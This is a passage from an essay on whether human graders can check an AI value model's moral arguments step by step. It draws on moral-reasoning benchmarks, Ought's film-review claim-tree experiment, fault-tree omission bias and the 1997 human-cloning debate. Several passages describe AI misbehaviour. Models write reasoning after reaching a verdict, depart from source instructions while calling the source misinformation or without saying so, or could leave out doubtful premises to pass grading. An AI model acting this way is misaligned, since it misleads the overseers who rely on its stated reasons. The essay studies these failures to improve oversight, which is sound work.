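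Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, blame many of the low scores on the checklists. Some criteria combine several demands, such as that a solution be "suitable and humane". Zhu and Lazar had models rewrite the 44 percent of criteria that were too specific by MoReBench's own standard, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This shows how much a grade can depend on a criterion's wording. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because more general criteria are easier to meet and a model also did the scoring.

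Their other experiment bears more directly on omitted considerations. They asked models to write a checklist for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done, instead of an essay. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89 percent of the human criteria by weight, compared with 71 percent for its essays. For Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, the figures were 81 and 54 percent. So a model asked for a list may well include a consideration that its argument omits, which is a reason to make it state its premises explicitly. The lists still had gaps. In the 100 dilemmas where the models' lists seemed to miss human criteria most often, 101 of the points that only people listed were general duties and rights, compared with 31 of the points that only models listed.

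None of this directly tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues came closer in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026). They took moral arguments from three encyclopaedia articles and asked twelve models to supply either the missing conclusion or the missing premises. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a model finds all the right claims and adds no others. Much of the shortfall came from the question format. Claude Opus 4.5's score for finding premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66 when it was told how many to find. There is no human score for comparison.

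The researchers then removed the source text from the questions about conclusions, which barely lowered the scores and often raised them. They infer that the models already knew these arguments, since philosophers have discussed them for decades. A model can't rely on such knowledge when arguing about something no philosopher has discussed.

### Getting from a value to a precept

Every model in AMAeval matched the annotators less often on deriving precepts than on applying them. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since matching one of five labels is harder than matching one of two. The annotators agreed with each other about equally well on both steps. The kind of inference that derivation involves is a better reason to think it is less secure than application.

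Applying a precept is mostly deductive. Given a rule and a description of what happened, the task is to work out whether the rule was broken. Philosophers call deriving the precept *abductive*, which means reasoning back from an assumption to a claim that would imply it. In AMAeval, the model starts from the assumption that a person is loyal, for example, and looks for a precept such that anyone who followed it in this situation would be loyal. More than one precept can meet this condition.

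Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give care as an example. A utilitarian who cares about harm adds it up across everyone affected. A Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, whatever the total harm, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. All three can agree that harm matters and still disagree about what to do.

The same thing can happen with Lucas. Apart from the precept that life is sacred, the ones in this table are invented.

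| Value | A precept that helping the patient would satisfy | A precept that helping the patient would contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Relieve suffering that medicine cannot cure | Protect frightened patients from choices they cannot take back |
| Loyalty | Do not abandon a patient at the end | Keep faith with a profession that has promised not to kill |
| Sanctity | Treat a dying person's last wishes as sacred | Uphold the sanctity of life |

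In each row, it is easy to see whether helping the patient fits the precept, but the answer depends almost entirely on which precept the model derived. A model biased toward a particular verdict could reach it by deriving a precept that supports it each time, and a grader who saw only that precept might find it reasonable. Asking the model for several precepts per value and having graders compare them would help.

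People also seem to agree more about verdicts than about the principles behind them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 short moral cases. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 88 percent of the time. When they judged an everyday action wrong, they also chose one or more of ten principles to explain why, such as harm, justice or keeping promises. The overlap between two people's choices, meaning the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose, averaged only 0.42. For cases about whether an excuse was reasonable, the overlap on moral principles was 0.27.

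This is a problem for a scheme that relies on people agreeing on moral premises when they can't agree on a verdict. It may be less serious than it looks, because choosing from a list of ten leaves much more room for difference than answering yes or no. A person who didn't choose respect might still have accepted it if asked. Graders in the scheme would assess premises they are given, which is closer to what AMAeval's annotators did.

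Deriving a precept is even harder for an unprecedented option. With assisted suicide, graders can test a precept on cases they know, such as turning off a ventilator or giving a dose of morphine that might shorten a life. For the two people who want to share all their memories, the value model might derive a precept from loyalty. But loyalty might require partners to hold nothing back from each other, or it might equally require them to keep their friends' confidences from each other.

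To choose between these, a grader has to judge whether someone who followed the precept in that situation would be loyal. Nobody has ever seen loyalty or betrayal between people with shared memories, so the grader can only guess, which is what splitting the verdict was meant to avoid. If the model instead used a familiar precept that people can assess from experience, such as "keep your friends' secrets", the argument would need another premise, that this precept still applies when remembering a secret is the same as telling it. The grader could only guess about that premise too.

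### What AMAeval leaves untested

Galatolo and colleagues assume that language models can already list the relevant actions and predict their consequences, so the benchmark doesn't grade either ability. Annotators took each predicted consequence as given. In one scenario, Emma reports her employer for selling a dangerous product, and the company then recalls it and lays off many of her colleagues. One argument objected that the authorities might act too slowly to protect consumers. Annotators reasonably marked it wrong because the scenario stipulated the recall. In a real decision, that objection could be the most important point. For the memory-sharing clinic, the forecast that couples would feel closer was among the least certain premises, and rejecting it reversed the verdict.

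The fixed list of five values also leaves out liberty, which psychologists later added to Moral Foundations Theory, as Kierans and colleagues mention. Many people support assisted suicide because they think the decision belongs to the patient. An argument could get full marks on all five values without mentioning the patient's right to choose, though the model might bring it in under care or fairness. Kierans and colleagues complain more generally that benchmarks can only test for the features their designers anticipated.

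AMAeval also has no rule for combining values into a verdict. Suppose graders accept both that Lucas should relieve suffering and that he should uphold the sanctity of life. Helping the patient then gets a 1 on care and a 0 on sanctity. Lucas must refuse if sanctity works as a veto, but if the values are weighted, the answer depends on the weights. Leaving the scores uncombined suits an assistant that leaves the decision to its user, as Galatolo and colleagues intend, but not a value model, which has to produce a verdict.

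The scenarios are also familiar. Besides the cases of Lucas, Clara and Emma, they include those of a journalist who uncovers corruption and a public defender with a guilty client. Annotators could draw on news stories, films and often their own lives to judge them. High agreement about these cases wouldn't show that people would agree as much about a procedure nobody has undergone.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

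This grading may be beside the point if the model reached its verdict in some other way and wrote the argument afterwards. There is good evidence that this can happen. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by deleting a step from a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. For most models it rarely did. The main exception was OpenAI's o4-mini, where deleting a step changed the answer 74 to 88 percent of the time on five of six tasks. The tasks included mathematics and judging the tone of a text, and none was reported as a moral question.

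Reasoning can also look responsible while it leads the model away from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports on models instructed to stay faithful to a source text. In 65 percent of its reasoning traces on one set of sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. When GPT-4o failed, it usually departed from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning. The problem varies a lot between models, and DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful about 81 percent of the time. A reader who saw only Claude's reasoning, without the original instruction, would have had little reason to object to it, and graders who see one premise at a time have even less information to judge by.

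The evidence is weaker for moral questions. In MoReBench, models with better reasoning traces didn't reliably give better final answers. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and with so few models neither figure was statistically significant. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that MoReBench and similar benchmarks judge reasoning without looking at the model's internal states. Kasat and colleagues, who found mismatches between some models' moral arguments and their choices, suggest testing models on dilemmas where the most high-minded language points to one action and sound logic to another.

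But the objection doesn't refute the argument for a particular verdict, because an argument, like a proof, can be sound however the model found it. Galatolo and colleagues similarly hold that the validity of ethical advice doesn't depend on its origin.

Graders can learn very little about the model's next verdict from a sound argument for its last one. Suppose a value model approves anything that two adults ask for and writes whatever argument fits. For the memory-sharing clinic, it cites three months of counselling, and graders rightly accept that premise. A second clinic offers the same operation with no counselling. Anyone who believed the first argument was the model's real reasoning would expect it to reject this clinic, but it approves again and cites different premises. Graders may catch the mistake if they check the second argument as carefully as the first, so they can't skip that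 check just because the first argument was good.

Developers could look for this by changing the facts, much as the deletion test changes the reasoning. They could describe the first clinic again, but say that only one applicant in five understands the operation. If the model still approves, its verdict probably never depended on how many applicants understood it.

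## Movie reviews judged one step at a time, and the evidence nobody missed

Nobody could check whether good grades from AMAeval's annotators led to a correct verdict, because a moral dilemma has no answer key. Film reviews are easier to check, since anyone who reads a whole review can usually tell whether the critic liked the film. In January 2020 Ought, a research organisation, published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which describes an experiment in which people judged claims about reviews they hadn't read. Each person saw one step of an argument for a claim. Ought then compared the combined result with the opinion of an expert who had read the review.

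### Claim trees and rebuttal quotes

The expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a *root claim* about it that the expert considered at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a *claim tree*, in which subclaims support the root claim and quotations from the review support each subclaim.

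A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step using only *rebuttal quotes*, which were further passages from the review. A rebuttal quote might show that the first expert had taken a line out of context, but the second expert couldn't add an explanation.

Some participants saw a subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all its subclaims were true. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before deciding.

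Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the root claim. At depth 1, quotes supported the root claim directly. At depth 2, subclaims came between the quotes and the root claim.

### One bad step sinks the claim

Ought combined the grades with a weakest-step rule, under which a claim counted as true only if graders found every step in its tree likely to be valid. This suits an untrusted arguer, because several true steps can't make up for a false one.

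The rule can be too lenient, because it ignores that doubts about separate steps add up. Five independent steps that are each 80 percent likely to be true would pass any threshold below 80 percent, though all five would be true only about a third of the time. The rule can also be too harsh on long arguments. If graders wrongly reject one sound step in ten, a sound argument with five steps passes only 59 percent of the time.

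It also treats every subclaim as necessary. Suppose a tree supports "the reviewer liked the film" with one subclaim about the acting and another about the photography. If the photography subclaim fails, the root claim fails too, even though the acting subclaim might be enough to support it.

### What the graders got right

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments across the three depths. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps, an average of just over four per tree.

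When people saw only the claim, they were guessing. Their median estimate was 50 percent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the original 51 claims correctly. They had no strong opinions about these claims beforehand, so belief bias could have little effect. It would be a much bigger concern with a moral verdict, because people are much more likely to have strong opinions about it already.

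With depth-2 trees, the method classified 69 percent of the claims correctly. Calling every claim false would have given 51 percent accuracy. The method's precision was 91 percent (10 of the 11 claims it accepted were true), and its recall was 42 percent (it accepted 10 of the 24 true claims).

It isn't clear that the subclaims helped. At depth 1, accuracy was 65 percent, precision 82 percent and recall 36 percent. With so few trees, these figures are hardly different from those at depth 2. Depth-2 graders who judged root claims could also read more text than depth-1 graders. The experiment gives some evidence that people judge better with an argument than without one, but it doesn't show that splitting the argument further improves their judgment.

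These figures also depend on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. At least four people graded each step. Ought put their grades in order, took the one at a chosen percentile, and passed the step if that grade was above a threshold. Changing the percentile and threshold changed the results considerably.

| Grade that counts | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
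| 1st percentile (almost the lowest) | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th percentile (the median) | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The first row is the main result. Each depth-2 tree had about 32 grades, and with this setting one very low grade could be enough to reject the claim. This strict rule helped because graders tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average grade was above 50 percent even when the claim was false.

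Settings with similar accuracy can also lead to opposite mistakes. At the 25th percentile, only one true claim had a step graded below 25 percent, compared with nine false claims. A threshold of 25 percent would have accepted 23 of the 24 true claims and 16 of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy would be 65 percent, close to the headline figure, but it would approve four claims in five. This difference would matter a great deal to anyone using a value model to decide whether a clinic may perform an irreversible operation.

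Ought cared most about avoiding false positives, so it looked for the settings with the highest recall that kept precision above 80 percent. A search like this can find a good result by luck. For the bare claims, where people were guessing, the search found a setting with perfect precision, but that setting accepted only two claims, which both happened to be true.

### The film that China banned

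Ought examined the errors more closely using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent. It counted nine false positives (false claims that the method accepted), although its accuracy figures for the same setting imply eight. Ought reports that in eight of the nine, graders had overlooked the absence of key evidence.

In one of them, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached audiences around the world even though China had banned the film. The tree had four subclaims:

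1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Almost everything in the root claim appears in this list. The politics are in the first three subclaims, and the ban, the spread and the reviewer's pleasure are in the fourth. But none of them includes the claim that the reviewer was pleased *because the political statement* was spreading, so all four could be true and the root claim still false. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history.

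Graders could have found this gap without reading the review, just by asking what the excitement in the fourth subclaim was about. The second expert couldn't point it out to them because the reviewer never wrote that their pleasure had nothing to do with politics. It's much harder to use a quotation to show that a connection is missing than to contradict a statement.

The count of eight calls for some caution. The researchers diagnosed the errors themselves, knowing the right answers, and also blamed overly complex steps in seven of the same eight trees. They also decided that three of the eight root claims were not necessarily false, so the graders may have made no mistake in those cases.

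In other trees, the evidence against the claim existed but was too spread out to quote. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". By "kids" and "brats" the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and various details showed this, such as the fact that one was a college graduate. Ought described the pattern with two probabilities. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text, then

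P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

Taken alone, the quotation makes the claim more likely than not, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. Rebuttals could be only about 200 characters long. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

### Approval that no sentence states

The method also rejected 12 true claims (false negatives). Mistakes by the experts who wrote the trees contributed to eight of these errors. In six, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small tree.

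One review described a film about a decent woman called Ruth and the small cruelties of her day. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and takes a new book to a bar, where a stranger gives away the plot. No single sentence gives much evidence of whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable.

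The details in a paragraph can together be strong evidence even when each is weak alone. Suppose each of five details is twice as likely to appear in a favourable review as in an unfavourable one, and the details are independent. A reader who starts out 50 percent confident that the review is favourable reaches 67 percent after one detail and 97 percent after all five. A grader who sees only two of them reaches 80 percent.

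Ought expected larger trees to help with this. But someone still has to consider all five details together, so the tree needs a step that contains them all, which conflicts with the aim of keeping each step simple. Considerations for or against an unprecedented option may be similar. For example, there may be several doubts, each too faint for anyone to refuse permission because of it, that together make a strong case against the option.

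The experiment couldn't show that grading steps is better than reading the whole review, because it defined the right answer as the opinion of someone who had read the whole review. It's harder to say whether holistic judgment also makes answers to moral questions more accurate, and the controversy over human cloning is more directly relevant to that.

### A car that won't start

The graders of the China tree missed a gap in an argument about something unfamiliar. People also miss gaps in subjects they know well. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed this with a diagram of why a car fails to start. A *fault tree* sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees for hazards too new to have much of a record, which in the 1970s included nuclear power.

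The same researchers later gave the details in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). One group of students saw a tree with six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

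Students with the full tree gave 19.5 percent to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to "all other problems." A group that couldn't see the first three branches should have given "all other problems" the sum, 46.8 percent, if they had allowed for what was missing, but they gave it 14 percent.

| Group | Missing branches | Number of people | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
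|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches people could see. In the first group, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent, although nothing about batteries had changed. The instructions had even included a warning that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

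The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, but Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did somewhat better by one measure, moving about 41 percent of the missing share to "other", compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same tree, though both groups were small.

A second study by Fischhoff and colleagues replicated the effect. It also found that seeing a pruned tree, with some causes of failure left out, led people to judge a car less likely to fail to start.

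Neither result shows that the people with the full tree were right. The researchers compared the groups with each other, not with a count of real breakdowns, and people may overrate a branch simply because it is on the page. But the two sets of estimates can't both be accurate, and they differed because the groups saw different versions of the diagram.

### Why people overlook what is missing

*Availability* is the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. On this explanation, someone who sees "battery" and "fuel" thinks of flat batteries and empty tanks, but not of a broken ignition switch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested this against two alternatives. People may file a missing cause under a branch they can see (ambiguity), or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Russo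 and Kolzow found that availability was a broad threat to such estimates and ambiguity added to it, but they could trace none of the effect to credibility.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) proposes that people start by giving each listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, this bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, although leading experts in decision analysis still had it. But equal shares probably can't fully explain the car results. The causes that the first pruned tree grouped under "other" had four of the seven branches in the full tree, or 57 percent, and one of the four in the pruned tree, or 25 percent. Even people who ignored everything they knew about cars would therefore lower their estimate by only 32 points, while the two groups of students lowered theirs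 by 33 and 38.

The explanations suggest different remedies. If availability is to blame, graders should write down their own considerations before they see the model's list. If people lean towards equal shares, different graders should see the considerations grouped in different ways, to check whether the answer changes with the grouping.

### An unlisted harm in a value model's argument

The argument for the memory-sharing clinic left out other people's secrets. The fault-tree results suggest that graders would give too little weight to an "anything else" line added to catch such omissions.

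Suppose the clinic's graders are as insensitive as the first group of students, the listed drawback subtracts 5 points, and the benefits add 7. The graders guess that 14 percent of the total harm is missing from the list, so they estimate the harm at 5 / 0.86, or about 5.8. The total is +1.2, and the operation remains permissible. But if the missing share is really 46.8 percent, the harm is 5 / 0.532, or about 9.4, and the total is −2.4. The line for "anything else" would then make the argument look more careful without correcting the wrong verdict.

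The weakest-step rule doesn't help here, because a consideration that isn't in the argument can't be its weakest step. The rule may even make omissions more common, because a model trained against it gets a better result by leaving out any doubtful premise the argument can do without. A grader can catch the omission only at the top step, when checking whether the verdict follows from everything below it. The graders of the China tree made that check and missed the gap.

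They at least had the four subclaims and the claim in front of them. The people with pruned fault trees had to remember something they already knew about cars. With an unprecedented option, there may be nothing to remember. Slovic and colleagues mention that DDT came into widespread use before scientists had considered that it might have side effects. They also describe the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. An inspector who checked the cargo door and the controls separately might have approved both.

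### Letting critics explain what is absent

Ought's main proposal for reducing false positives was to let the second expert write rebuttals as claims, each with its own supporting quotes and rebuttal. This would probably have helped with the banned film, because a rebuttal could have stated that the reviewer was excited about the film's art and quoted the supporting passage. Ought also suggested training the graders and making each step simpler, which requires larger trees. For false negatives, it proposed using deeper trees and having several people check each root claim before anyone builds an argument for it. It hadn't tried any of these when it published the results.

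Written rebuttals look like the most useful of these for a value model, because graders could assess a critic's claim about an omission as one more premise. But the critic has to think of the omission first. The rebutter in Ought's experiment had read the review, which contained the missing evidence, while a critic of an unprecedented option has no complete text to consult. Larger trees also give a dishonest arguer more places to hide a false step, which became a serious problem in later debates about physics.

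Naming more considerations can also make graders overestimate risk. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised the remote risk of contamination by new organisms. They soon regretted it as the public debate filled with frightening speculation. A critic that lists 20 remote harms might therefore lead graders to reject an option they ought to accept. The critic should have to give evidence of how likely and how serious each harm is, and graders should assess that evidence as strictly as they assess the model's own premises.

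Language models could serve as critics or graders, but there is little evidence about whether they notice this kind of gap. Kierans and colleagues point out that evaluations usually score a model's final verdict and rarely its intermediate reasoning. They add that hardly any evaluation checks if a model, given an unfamiliar situation, can pick out what matters morally in it. Zhu and Lazar found that models include more considerations in a checklist than in an essay, which is mildly encouraging, but philosophers had already written the criteria for the dilemmas in that study.

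Researchers could adapt the fault-tree experiment to test this. They would take arguments whose important considerations people already agree on, delete one from each, and see how often model graders object. They could also include complete arguments, to catch graders that complain about everything. Good results would show that a model can find gaps in familiar arguments. But researchers couldn't build the same test for an operation that nobody has undergone, because they would have no complete list of considerations to start from.

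## Human cloning in 1997: a list of harms against an objection to the whole

In February 1997 the Observer reported that scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned an adult sheep. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell, producing a lamb called Dolly. If the technique worked in people, a woman could give birth to her own identical twin. Nobody had ever met such a child, so cloning a person was an unprecedented option, and governments had to decide about it quickly. President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to examine the question.

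The commission listed possible harms and the values on each side. Leon Kass (1998) argued instead in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that people should trust their revulsion at cloning as a whole, even if they couldn't fully explain it.

### The premise that carried the commission's verdict

In the final chapter of its June 1997 report, *Cloning Human Beings*, the commission concluded that it was morally unacceptable "at this time" for anyone to try to create a child by cloning. The commission did not label its premises as factual or moral, but most are easy to sort.

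| Premise | Kind | Part in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The technique would expose the fetus and the child to serious physical risks | Factual | Carried the conclusion |
| Doctors and researchers must not impose unacceptable risks on a future child | Moral | Needed alongside the first premise |
| The child might have a weaker sense of individuality and autonomy | Factual | Left for further debate |
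| Parenting and family life would get worse | Mixed | Left for further debate |
| Widespread cloning would open the door to eugenics and to treating people as objects | Mixed | Left for further debate |
| People should make their own choices about having children | Moral | Counted against a ban |
| Science should be free, and may bring medical breakthroughs | Mixed | Counted against a broad ban |

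The report also included a rule for combining these considerations, under which society should limit such a personal choice only when the benefits of a ban "clearly outweigh" the value of keeping the decision private. The commission agreed that safety was reason enough for a ban for now. The Roslin scientists had transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one lamb, a success rate too low to accept for a child.

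Because the verdict depended on a factual premise, it could change with the facts. The commission asked for a federal ban that Congress would have to review after three to five years. Clinton then sent Congress a bill that would have banned attempts to clone a person and required further review of the ethics (Clinton 1997, *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*). Congress did not pass it.

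Kass complained that once cloning became safe, the commission would have "not one agreed-upon reason to object". The campaign group RAFI, now called ETC Group, accused it of having "reduced the broad moral debate solely to a question of safety". This is a fair criticism of how the premises were chosen. The verdict was based on safety because people with very different moral views could all accept that concern, but their agreement doesn't make it the most important one. A value model that learned to use only premises that nearly every grader accepts would have the same weakness. Its arguments would get good grades but leave out whatever people disagreed about.

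The commission didn't claim to have settled the other questions. It said the psychological and social concerns might justify a ban later, and that people needed more time to think about them.

### What revulsion might pick up

Kass, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, had testified before the commission. The first version of his essay appeared in *The New Republic* just before the commission reported. He granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that once repelled them. But he wrote that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom "beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".

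One of Kass's examples is incest between a father and a daughter who consents. If this were wrong only because any children would risk genetic disease, contraception would make it acceptable, and very few people believe that. Either their verdict has no good basis or it rests on something besides genetic risk. Kass thinks the second is obviously more likely, and that people's revulsion isn't suspect just because they can't fully justify it.

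Kass also argues that lists of harms go wrong because people have to decide what kind of thing cloning is before they can list its harms. If they see it as another fertility treatment, they will ask whether the parents have good motives. If they see it as the exercise of a right, they will ask about consent and bodily injury. If they see it as a way to improve the species, they will ask which traits to copy. In each case, Kass thinks, they miss the question of what it means to bring a child into the world, and whether cloning turns begetting a child into manufacturing one. Graders could assess every item on such a list correctly without considering that question.

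If people can respond to a pattern before they can describe it, their verdict may rightly go beyond the reasons they give. Readers of the film review about Ruth's day, for example, knew that the critic liked the film, though the critic never said so. Many philosophers also hold that a whole can be better or worse than its parts would suggest.

Cloning even provides a plausible example of an emergent consideration. Identical twins share their genes, but they start life together, so neither can look at the other to see how her own life might turn out. Ordinary children can watch their parents grow old, but they have a new mixture of genes. A cloned child would have what Kass calls "a genotype that has already lived", and might feel that someone else had already lived her life. She could suffer from that feeling even if she badly overestimated how much genes determine. Someone who recoils at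 the idea of a mother and daughter who are twins may be responding to this without having worked it out.

Once somebody has worked out the objection to the whole, it can go on the list of harms. Kass himself turned much of his revulsion into three objections: cloning would confuse the child's identity, make children into products, and give parents despotic control over them. Graders could assess each of these. He maintained only that such an account would always be incomplete.

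How far this gets him depends on how well revulsion tracks wrongdoing. Kass makes a modest claim, that widespread revulsion is evidence that something is wrong, and a much stronger one, that the burden of argument falls "entirely" on those who dismiss it. The modest claim requires only that people recoil from wrong practices more often than from harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they recoil from 90 percent of new practices that are wrong and 60 percent of those that are harmless. Someone who starts out undecided, at 50 percent, should then be 60 percent sure that a revolting new practice is wrong:

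0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

If people recoiled from only 10 percent of harmless practices, the answer would be 90 percent. Kass's stronger claim depends on something like this second case.

### The record of disgust

The critics' best evidence is that revulsion has misled people before. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, points out that many people were once disgusted by interracial marriage and by the presence of disabled people in public places. People also fail to feel disgust at some real wrongs. Racism and sexism have been popular in many societies, and people often admire sharp business practices.

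Interracial marriage gives the critics a better example of mistaken repugnance than in vitro fertilisation (IVF) does, because hardly anyone who defends repugnance today would defend it in that case. IVF looks like another false alarm because, as McConnell and Kennett note, Kass directs his argument at IVF as well as cloning, and most people now see IVF as an ordinary treatment. But later acceptance doesn't prove that the earlier revulsion was mistaken. Kass could reply that people have simply become used to something bad, and he quotes the remark by Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov that "man gets used to everything".

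Nussbaum doesn't object to emotions in general. She told the journalist Julian Sanchez, in *Discussing Disgust*, that an angry person can give others a reason to share the anger, as a parent whose child has been murdered can. Someone who finds gay men disgusting has no comparable reason to offer. She thinks disgust involves a fear of contamination and a wish not to be an animal, which people then project onto groups they look down on. She accepts that disgust helps people avoid physical dangers, such as milk that smells bad.

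This explanation is open to dispute. A reviewer of *Hiding from Humanity* in Metapsychology suggested that disgust might be a way of acknowledging our animal nature instead of hiding from it. Nussbaum's theory also fits prejudice against groups better than it fits cloning, where people recoiled from something scientists and parents might do. The historical record is a stronger argument because it shows that disgust has led people into serious mistakes, whatever its cause.

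Her contrast with anger suggests a useful test, asking people who reject an option to give a reason that others could assess. Kass would object that the test assumes such reasons can always be given, when the deepest ones may be impossible to state. He may be right, but someone disgusted by interracial marriage could have said the same. If neither of them can give a reason, nobody else can tell which one is responding to a real wrong.

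Kass's examples don't help much with this either. Murder and rape have victims, so a short list of harms accounts for most of what people think about them. People also have long experience of those crimes, and of incest. Even if revulsion is reliable in those cases, it doesn't follow that it's reliable about a kind of child nobody has met. Similarly, a value model's good record on familiar cases doesn't show that it's reliable on unprecedented ones.

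A defender of Kass in the Catholic magazine Commonweal compared repugnance to the inner voice that Socrates described, which told him only what not to do. Revulsion may then be a reason to stop, but it doesn't show which feature of the option people would need to change.

### The reversal test

People might also reject something new because they favour whatever they already have. Researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the second group, 58.3 percent chose to keep their own service and 5.8 percent chose the first group's.

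*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes this study and proposes a four-step test to detect the same bias in ethics. Its main example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent.

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity that people judge would have bad consequences overall, such as raising average intelligence.
2. Ask whether changing the quantity in the opposite direction would be good.
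3. If people say that this would be bad too, ask them why the present level should happen to be better than anything slightly above or below it.
4. If they can't give a good reason, suspect that they prefer the present level because it is the present level.

The reasoning is that a quantity can take many values, and only a few are likely to be a *local optimum*, a value from which any small change makes things worse. It would be a coincidence if the current value were one. But there can be good reasons why it is. Evolution may have put the ratio of heart size to body size close to its best value. The disruption of changing may also outweigh the benefit, as it would if everyone became four inches taller and needed new clothes and doorways.

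Bostrom and Ord add a *double reversal test* to deal with such drawbacks. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent treatment would exactly offset it. Most people would take the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless people damage their own brains. Hardly anyone would think they should. But people who let the rise happen have accepted the higher intelligence they would have rejected if someone had offered it at the start.

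Bostrom and Ord apply the simple test to the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but said it would not want to shorten lives either and didn't regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, the council needs to explain why.

Cloning is harder to test because it isn't a quantity that people can increase or decrease. The closest such quantity is parents' control over their children's traits. If more control would be bad, would less be good? Bostrom and Ord note that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think parents already have too much influence, so his view may pass the test. Kass might answer the same way, since he had doubts about several earlier reproductive technologies.

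Kass also reports that a friend put a different reversal to him. If people had always reproduced asexually and someone now invented sex, would Kass have to defend asexual reproduction because it was natural? He replied that human life could never have existed without sexuality, which gives animals a reason to seek out others and gives people love and an interest in the future. Even if he's right, this is an argument against replacing sexual reproduction altogether, and it doesn't show what would be wrong with a few cloned children when nearly everyone else was conceived in the usual way.

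The reversal test has a more serious limitation for unprecedented options in general. Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote that it becomes less decisive when the change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. In the case of the memory-sharing clinic, most couples wouldn't want to know less about each other than they do now, and many would be happier knowing a bit more, but knowing everything could still be a disaster. Someone who accepts a little more openness but refuses complete sharing therefore isn't showing bias.

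The test also concerns consequences, so it can't settle whether an act breaks a moral rule. It can check the parts of such an objection that depend on consequences, but Kass's claim that cloning violates the meaning of having a child mostly doesn't depend on them.

### Whether an overall rating adds anything

There is some evidence on whether people should make an overall judgment after scoring the parts. In 1955 the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman, then a 21-year-old lieutenant, to redesign its interview for new recruits. Interviewers had been talking to each recruit for 15 or 20 minutes and forming a general impression of how well he would do, but these impressions had proved almost useless as predictions.

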